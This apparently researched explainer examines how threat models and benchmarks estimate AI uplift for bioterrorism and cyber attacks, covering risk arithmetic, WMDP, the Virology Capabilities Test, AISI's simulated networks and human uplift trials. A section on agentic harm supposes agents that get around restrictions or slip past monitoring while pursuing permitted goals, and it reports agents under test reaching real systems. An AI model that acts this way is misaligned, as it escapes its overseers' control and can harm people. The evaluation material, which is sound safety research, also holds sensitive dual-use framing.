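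All these numbers are uncertain, so Righetti gives each parameter a range. A computer draws a value from every range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times to produce a distribution of results. The rounded figures in the table therefore don't multiply exactly to his results, and it is easier to start from the number of capable people in the simulation. That number is 89,000 at present and 981,000 in the AI scenario:

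89,000 × 0.084 per million × 0.20 = 0.15 per cent a year

981,000 × 0.0535 per million × 0.20 = 1.05 per cent a year

The middle figures are the average attempt rates that his results imply. An epidemic of this kind would occur about once in 670 years at the lower level of risk and about once in 95 years at the higher level.

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but Righetti's estimate of expected deaths grows only sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This is because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and he thinks such people are less likely to try. These estimates are long-run averages. In nearly every year nobody would die from such an attack, but in a very rare year millions might.

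#### How uncertain are the results?

The ranges around these estimates are very wide. Righetti's 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year for the present and from 0.15 to about 13 per cent for the AI scenario. For expected deaths, the intervals are 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. The two estimates share most of their uncertainty. If many people want to cause an epidemic, for example, both numbers are high. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

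Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, with 8,000 expected deaths in the AI scenario instead of Righetti's 14,000. Because they had seen his analysis, their broad agreement with him is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

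Some inputs rest on distant comparisons. Righetti bounded the share of people who overcome the practical obstacles using 23 sophisticated heists, of which 18 succeeded, and 32 plots against American presidents, of which 2 at least injured the target. This gave a range of 6 to 78 per cent. He rates the public evidence as low for three of his six parameters: ability in the laboratory, the share who try, and the chance that an attack spreads.

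Part of the increase also comes from Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI improved their chances. Multiplying the rounded figures in the table gives about 0.16 per cent for the present and 1.1 per cent for the AI scenario, close to the simulated results. If the rates of attempts stay the same, the second figure falls to about 0.7 per cent. A little under half of the increase therefore comes from people being more willing to try, which neither test measures.

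#### The effect of patience

Righetti's estimates of laboratory success also depend on how long people would keep trying. Of those who spend at least a month on a plot, he expects 32 per cent to continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. He based these figures on past terrorist cases and a survey of forecasters, and roughly checked them against ordinary behaviour such as keeping up a gym membership.

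In the survey, the median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months of work and a 7 per cent chance after a year. Most of the present risk from graduates therefore comes from the few who would persist for a year or more. To increase the risk greatly, an AI system would have to help the much larger number who give up within three to six months. An assistant that gives correct answers but leaves its user needing a year of practice would have a smaller effect, even with the same benchmark score.

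### If ten times as many people tried

Keep the number of capable people fixed, and suppose that the share who try is ten times lower or higher than Righetti estimates. The chance of an epidemic in a given year is then:

| Share who try | 89,000 capable people | 981,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the estimate | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Ten times the estimate | 1.5% | about 10% |

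With ten times as many attempts and no help from AI, the annual risk would be 1.5 per cent, which is higher than in the AI scenario at the estimated rate of attempts. A rate ten times lower or higher is within Righetti's uncertainty, since his range for people with doctorates is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year.

The risk in the right column is about seven times the risk in the left, whatever the rate of attempts. Evidence about capability can therefore support a claim about how much AI multiplies the risk, even if nobody knows how many people would try. But a government would probably respond differently to an increase from 0.015 to 0.1 per cent than to one from 1.5 to 10 per cent.

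Intent is hard to measure because few people want to cause mass death and those who do hide it. Public records also miss plots that people abandoned or that the police stopped quietly. For another weapon, Righetti writes, American records suggest about one incident every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions, over 30 times as many. Intelligence agencies may have better information than a developer usually does.

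David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism." People who do want to commit terrorism rarely have the skills and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI could supply the missing skills to people who already have the motive. If he is right, AI could make attacks more common even if no more people want to carry them out.

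### Were the threat models only speculation?

At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued that telling whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. In their view, the published research had neither, because the threat models were often speculative and the tests immature.

In four studies, people used chatbots to plan an attack or gather information for one. The earliest had at most about a dozen students and no comparison group that used only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, had such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give the number of participants or say clearly whether the result was significant.

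All four studies concerned information and planning, which come early in the chain. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking better information to success at the later steps. They concluded that the evidence didn't support the popular concern about the models of the time. But they said it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI increases the risk, and described it as a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

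This was a reasonable criticism of the evidence in 2024, although the studies were also poor evidence of safety. A study with 45 participants can easily miss a moderate effect, and Peppin and colleagues mention the small samples as a limitation. In large part, they wanted better research, including comparisons with the internet and analysis of the whole chain from intention to harm.

Righetti's calculation covers the whole chain and makes its assumptions explicit, so a critic can replace one of them and see how the result changes. But the assumptions are still guesses, and Righetti largely concedes the point about speculation by giving the evidence on three parameters low ratings.

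Jasper Götting of SecureBio has a different reply, aimed at the argument that chatbots only repeat what is already on the internet. He told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces, probably without success. That is plausible, since information has little effect if hardly anyone can find it. But the studies that compared chatbots with the internet found no significant difference, and his argument does not explain why. Their small number of participants and older models may explain it.

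Others reply that AI systems have improved since then. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused pandemic. TIME reports that their average estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of experts on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect AI to do this before 2030. SecureBio was already running the test and soon announced that leading systems outperformed virologists with doctorates on it.

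The forecasters' fivefold increase and Righetti's sevenfold one are not independent estimates, because he used their survey as evidence for several of his parameters. Their forecast is also hard to interpret, because it was conditional on AI passing the troubleshooting test and they were so wrong about when that would happen. They may have been right about the consequences of good troubleshooting and wrong only about the date. Or they may have seen the test as a distant milestone, which AI would pass only once it could also help in many other ways.

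The later evidence on practical help is less alarming. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, AI models provided no significant uplift. The trial took place in 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Peppin and colleagues claim that AI systems give little useful advice beyond what is on the internet, which is now much harder to defend than in 2024. They also doubt that good advice leads to success at the later steps, and that doubt is still justified.

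### When the system itself causes the harm

In all the examples so far, a person intends the harm, and NIST's guide covers only such deliberate misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, noted in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that accidents and misalignment would need separate guidance. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

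An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by using tools, could cause harm without anyone asking it to. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has ever started a biological-weapons project on its own. The article's greater concern is that an agent with a permissible goal, broad access to tools and weak supervision might take a dangerous path to that goal. The concern is less hypothetical in computer security, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had reached real systems.

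With the agent as the actor and its propensity in place of a criminal's intent, the other parts of the threat model change too. The agent's resources are the accounts, tools and computing power that it can use. The defences are limits on its access, monitoring, and people who have to approve certain actions. For a harm of this kind, a simple estimate is:

harmful actions per day = tasks per day × share in which the agent tries × share of attempts that would succeed × share that the defences miss

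Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a day, and in 1 of every 10,000 an agent tries to get around a restriction. Half of these attempts would succeed if nothing stopped them, and monitoring stops 99 per cent of that half. That leaves 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 harmful actions a day, or one every two days. If a more capable agent would succeed in 90 per cent of its attempts without monitoring, the figure rises to 0.9. If that agent tries to get around a restriction in only 1 task in a million, the figure falls to 0.009 a day, or about one every four months.

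A capability benchmark can help to estimate only the share of attempts that would succeed. Measuring propensity, or how often an agent behaves badly, requires other tests, which must be much larger if the behaviour is rare. If an agent behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A test the size of the physics benchmark, with 200 runs and no incidents, therefore rules out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an incident, and the agent would have to behave the same way in the test as in ordinary use.

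## How does a test built around a threat differ from a general science test?

A threat model can also guide the choice of test questions. The makers of a general science test divide a subject into topics and write questions that sample them. The makers of a threat-based test instead start from an obstacle that stops a particular actor, work out which ability would remove it, and write tasks that need that ability.

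A general test of business writing might have 200 items on letters, reports and grammar. For a test built around the swindler who doesn't know what a supplier's invoices look like, a tester could invent 50 suppliers, give the model the few documents about each that a stranger could find online, and have it write an invoice from each supplier. Experienced accounts clerks would then try to pick the model's invoices out of a pile of genuine-looking ones. A model that writes excellent letters might fail this test because it leaves out the order number.

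The narrower test is more informative about the swindler only if the tester has picked the right obstacle. If the second signature usually stops him, a model could fool every clerk in the test without earning him any more money.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes a sample text with this kind of reasoning. The actors are a small group with at most an undergraduate degree in science and about $15,000. The stated assumption is that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups. A model that gave expert advice on those techniques that novices could follow would be worrying, so the developer tests the model with troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. Because the assumption is stated, a reader who thinks money or secrecy is the bigger barrier can dispute it directly.

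A test designed around one type of actor may be of little use for assessing another. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, many biological evaluations focus on how much models help novices, which makes it hard to tell how useful models are becoming to experts.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a taxonomy of biological evaluations in December 2024. It sorts them into four domains:

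| Domain | What evaluators want to find out |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Whether the model knows general facts and concepts |
| Scientific reasoning | Whether it can do research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing literature |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | Whether it has the detailed knowledge for a particular step towards a biological threat |
| Automated processes | Whether it can carry out such steps itself |

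Evaluators can write tests for the top two domains from a biology syllabus, but they need a threat model for the bottom two because they have to know the steps of an attack. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. It includes in each stage the tacit knowledge needed to fix problems there.

The taxonomy separates the method of evaluation from the stage being tested. Evaluators can study the same stage with a benchmark, a controlled study of human participants, or a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker and probe the model in conversation. A benchmark is the easiest to repeat on the next model, but a red team can follow up on a surprising answer. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of refusals, describes tests of applied research tasks as a step closer to real-world uplift than tests of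 recall, but says that only studies of human performance test the threat models directly.

### Building questions from an attacker's tasks

A question about a dangerous stage may still be a poor test of threat, because a model adds almost nothing if it gives an answer that a search engine gives immediately. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) try to take this comparison into account when choosing questions.

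The researchers worked only on bacterial threats. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide an attack into 9 categories and 27 smaller elements, and then listed 117 tasks that an attacker might have to carry out. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might have about those tasks. The non-experts took part because novices ask different questions from specialists. The researchers then removed or merged questions that were unclear, repetitive, easy to answer without AI or about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. About 30 per cent of these concern decisions that come before the attacker acquires anything, which an ordinary biology exam would hardly cover.

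Ackerman and colleagues did not test any model. They planned to turn the questions into prompts later and keep those that ordinary search tools could not answer. Their paper is therefore evidence about how to design such a test but not about how dangerous current models are.

Their main argument for grouping questions by task is that a total score can hide which tasks a model can help with. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a test has 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One model answers 4 questions correctly in every group and scores 40. Another answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. If each group covers one step, and the actor is stuck at a step where the second model scores zero, the model with the lower total may help him more. A model may also fail 75 per cent of a test but correctly answer the 25 per cent that together explain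 one whole task.

As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody involved had ever planned a biological attack. They relied on past cases and on deduction, and a real attacker might find a route that none of the experts thought of. They therefore recommend using benchmarks together with red-teaming.

### WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test

Three existing tests often serve as indicators of biological risk, although they have quite different origins.

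The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark began with threat models. Academics and consultants outlined ways in which AI could assist biological, chemical and cyber attacks, then wrote four-choice questions about what an attacker would need to know (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000.

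The test is a proxy because Li and colleagues did not want to publish dangerous knowledge. Their questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, lies close to it or is a component of it. A similar test about burglary might have questions on how safes work in general, but none on how to open a particular safe.

Li and colleagues think that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model without the surrounding knowledge probably can't help much, while a model with it may still be unable to combine it into a sequence of steps. This reasoning fails if the low score comes from refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids that problem on the chemistry questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers, without having it write a reply. But as the report notes, such a score can't show whether the model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

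The biology part of WMDP has also become fairly easy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78.1 and 86.4 per cent for four models on the 1,273 questions in this part. Even the two specialised programming models among them scored 78.1 and 83.2 per cent. These two probably picked up the facts along with everything else in their training data, since their developers seem unlikely to have been aiming for expertise in biological threats.

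FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure how well AI systems can assist with biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as finding a result in a paper, reading a figure or spotting a mistake in a protocol, and FutureHouse had biologists answer questions for comparison. Developers later used it for safety testing. For example, the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists LAB-Bench and WMDP among the preliminary tests for whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

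LAB-Bench is a reasonable first check for this purpose. A model that can't follow a protocol is unlikely to be able to explain to a novice why an experiment failed. But a high score may mean only that the model is useful to biologists, which is what FutureHouse set out to measure. G42's framework goes on to more direct tests, including trials in which people do safe laboratory work with and without a model.

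The Virology Capabilities Test is the troubleshooting test that SecureBio ran while forecasters were still predicting when AI would match experts on it. It concerns the tacit knowledge of laboratory workers. Here is an invented item of this kind, about bread:

> A baker's loaves rise well in the tin but collapse in the oven. The same recipe worked in winter, when the kitchen was colder. Which of these statements are right?
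> (a) The dough has probably risen for too long.
> (b) More yeast should solve the problem.
> (c) The warmer kitchen is a likely cause.
> (d) A shorter rise is worth trying.
> (e) The flour must be too old.

The correct statements are (a), (c) and (d), and a solver gets the point only by choosing exactly those three. A random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 4 on a WMDP question.

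Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the real test, and a leading model scored 43.8, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The experts' score is low partly because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. If every question had five statements, an expert who judged each one correctly 74 per cent of the time would get all five right on only 22 per cent of the questions (0.74⁵). A model that was right about 85 per cent of the statements would score about 44. On this rough calculation, the model is clearly more accurate than the experts, but not twice as accurate.

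Experts may also score low because some answers in the key are wrong or reflect the habits of one laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check this, because SecureBio keeps the questions private.

| | WMDP | LAB-Bench | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Threat models for three kinds of attack | The work of a biology research assistant | Practical problems in virology laboratories |
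| Format | One right answer out of four | Multiple choice | Every right statement in a list |
| Role of experts | Checked the questions | Took the test for comparison | Averaged 22.1% |
| Link to a threat | Knowledge close to what an attacker needs | Added later by developers | Advice that could replace an experienced colleague |

None of the three involves laboratory work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that success on written tasks may not predict success in the lab.

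### Why a general biology score is a weak substitute

A developer who used a general science benchmark to save money would learn very little from the total score about the ability that matters in this threat model, which is troubleshooting a failed experiment. GPQA, for example, has about 105 biology questions, by *BioTIER*'s count. Suppose that 5 of them involve troubleshooting. A model that got all 5 wrong would lose less than 5 percentage points, while the sampling margin for a score of 80 per cent on 105 questions is nearly 8 points either way.

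A developer can also remove hazardous knowledge from a model while leaving most of its general knowledge in place. Li and colleagues did this with a method called unlearning. They trained a model to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text while keeping its processing of harmless text close to the original. Its score on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, fell sharply, but it kept most of its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test. The MMLU score alone would have given little sign that the model had changed.

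Without such a deliberate change, the scores tend to rise together, partly because the tests share content. Being able to read a protocol helps with general biology, LAB-Bench and troubleshooting questions, and Li and colleagues chose topics close to hazardous ones. Larger models with more training are also usually better at nearly everything, as the programming models' WMDP scores suggest. These reasons come from the design of the tests and from studies of other benchmarks, so they don't establish how strongly scores on these three tests correlate.

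A higher general score is thus a good reason to run the specific tests again, but it can't replace them.

### In cyber security, the test can resemble the attack

Testers can build an imitation of a company's network from the same kinds of computers and software as a real one. The model then has to carry out an attack on it, whereas in a written biology test it only has to give advice. The network test therefore gives much more direct evidence of how the model would perform on real tasks.

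The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the network has about 20 machines in four sections and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so the human comparison is only approximate. In that earlier paper, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with the same limit of 10 million tokens.

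With a limit of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers the first result for GPT-5.5, and the later figures are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete attacks |
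|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By the Wilson method, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of 11 to 60 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate of 31 to 83 per cent. In a long chain, small improvements at each step also produce large increases in the share of attacks completed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of them to finish 30 per cent of its attacks, and at 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. The average number of completed steps changes more smoothly and is a useful second measure.

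The Last Ones still leaves out much of what a real attacker faces. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common defensive software, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

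AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was therefore saturated for the best models the first time AISI used it.

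Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further differences from a real company, including the lack of ordinary users and cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.

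These omissions mostly make the test easier than a real attack, but other features could make the results underestimate what a model can do. AISI thinks a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

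Even a test on a perfect copy of a real network would cover only part of the threat model. AISI gave the models their goal, so the results don't show how often anyone would pursue it. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Should the questions be secret?

The better a test matches a threat, the more dangerous it may be to publish. Ackerman and colleagues withheld their list of 117 tasks because the tasks, put in order, could serve as a blueprint for an attack. They also left the details of four of the nine categories out of the public version of their paper. Secrecy helps prevent contamination too, in which a model is trained on the test material, by accident or on purpose.

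Li and colleagues argue that tests should be public, because outsiders can't compare models or find out whether a safety method works when each developer has its own private test. They needed a public set of questions to show that unlearning reduces a model's hazardous knowledge, and other researchers can now try their own methods on the same questions. They also object that private tests tend to cover a few specific routes to harm, so a low score on one such test gives little assurance about other routes.

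Publishing a test also lets outsiders find its mistakes, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam. In a secret test of dangerous abilities, an error in the answer key might go unnoticed for years and make a model look safer or more capable than it is.

As a compromise, WMDP had sensitive information filtered out before its release, which left its questions further from the threat. STREAM's sample text suggests another approach, in which a developer publishes the threat model, the ability being tested and the kind of question, but not necessarily the questions themselves. Readers can then judge the reasoning, although they still have to trust the answer key.

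Vetted outsiders could check the answer key without making it public. Ackerman and colleagues already offer their full list of categories and elements, on request, to people with a record of work on AI safety. An auditor wouldn't need to see every question in a large secret test. If experts checked 60 questions chosen at random and found no wrong answers in the key, the share of wrong answers in the whole key would probably be below about 5 per cent, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to test runs without an incident. The auditor would have to choose the questions, because a sample the developer picked would prove very little.

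## Do high scores mean that a model helps people do more?

A benchmark score measures how a model does on its own, even if the answer key has no errors. A threat model depends on how much better a person does with the AI model than without it, and researchers have to run trials with people to measure that. Two such trials from 2026 used much the same AI models, from around the middle of 2025. In one, novices did far better on written and computer-based biology tasks when they had the models. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and very few finished the main sequence of tasks, with or without the models.

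### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The sets included LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam, as well as longer design and coding problems. People had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Everyone could search the web. For some tasks, people could also use several leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers.

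Ten of the participants had no science background. They did the written tasks over two months, alternating between working with the models and without them. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences in ability matter less. But the sample is small, and the researchers alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of randomizing it. The other 47 participants had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, either with the models or without.

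Zhang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. The figure is actually a ratio of odds, where

odds = share of answers right / share of answers wrong

Without the models, people got about 5 per cent right, so their odds were 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 per cent, which is about three and a half times as high. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the lower end would take accuracy from 5 to 12 per cent, a large gain for people who already had internet access.

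On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with the models and 5.1 per cent without them. Experts without AI scored about 22 per cent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three task sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues wanted novices to have ample time, so the comparison may favour the novices.

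The models often did better still without a novice involved:

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the molecular biology test, novices could have roughly doubled their score by copying a model's answers. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models beat even the best single model, which scored 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But leaked answers may also account for part of the lead. Zhang and colleagues report that a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and that they stopped collecting data on it early for this reason.

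On a long virology design problem, the models gave no advantage. People scored 53.4 per cent with them and 58.2 per cent without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it, and they suspect that this removed much of the help a model could have given. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

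### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the laboratory trial mentioned in the discussion of threat models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

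The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedure. The researchers told them only what to achieve, and the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

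Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main outcome. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

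The tasks also had milestones, which were lower standards meant to capture partial success:

| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with models | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

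More people with the models completed the virus task than reached its milestone, because completion and the milestone measured different properties of the sample. On the warm-up task, handling very small volumes of liquid, 82 per cent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 78 per cent of those without. None of these differences between the groups is statistically significant among all 153 people.

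The group with models was ahead on most of these measures, and the results for individual steps show the same pattern. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the steps overlap. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the four before it, so a few extra people who get far can raise the completion rate for several steps at once. An analysis based on the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent that the models helped, depending on the task.

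The evidence of a benefit is clearest for growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with models completed the task, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. If models had no effect, a difference at least that large in their favour would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and the chance of at least one such result in four independent tests is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.975⁴). The result is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that models help with this one task.

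### What a null result can rule out

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not rule out an effect in either direction. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The interval for the difference between the two rates runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9.

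The interval does rule out some large effects. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would complete the core sequence with only the internet and 27 per cent with the models. Their predicted gain of 15 percentage points lies well outside the interval. The interval also excludes the 10-point gain that Righetti's risk model assumes for its AI scenario, although he had in mind science graduates and a three-month trial. The forecasters may still have been right in proportional terms, because 27 is 2.25 times 12, which is inside the interval for the ratio.

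The trial was too small mainly because so few people succeeded. In planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 8.6 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 8.6 corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. The assumed rates give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the researchers chose. If the models had actually doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and detecting that would take about 450 people per group. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have missed such an effect nearly two times out of three.

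They also combined all five tasks in one analysis, which assumes that the models' effect varies between tasks around an average and that people differ in skill. It estimates that the models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is above 1, even though fewer people finished the sequence with models than without, because the analysis also uses data from the tasks on which people with models did better.

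The researchers turned to this analysis only after low success rates had weakened the planned one, so it is weaker evidence. Still, it is consistent with the step-by-step results, and a modest benefit seems more likely than either no effect or a very large one.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test before treating a null result as evidence of safety. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be tolerable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If a government had decided beforehand to accept a gain of up to 10 percentage points, the laboratory trial would have supported the claim that these models stayed within the limit, but it would not have done so for a limit of 5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, since missing a dangerous effect is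 worse than a false alarm. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase, which seems lenient because a doubling could already matter if many people were trying.

### Smaller trials, and trained scientists

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. None had worked in a biology laboratory. They had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

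On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26 per cent of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it. Experts also offered anyone who was stuck help that a lone novice wouldn't have, and this may have narrowed the gap.

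Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should concentrate on describing how people use a model rather than on statistical significance. That is sensible with ten participants, and some of the study's observations help to explain the larger trial. But a threat model requires an estimate of how much the AI model helps people, and a description of how they use it can't replace that estimate.

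OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with scientists instead of novices. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 suggest changes to a routine procedure for copying DNA. Scientists carried out the changes and reported the results, which the model used to suggest further changes. The best version yielded 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA. The scientists gave the model no ideas of their own, so this is good evidence that it could contribute useful ones. The experiment did not measure uplift, because no group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without the model.

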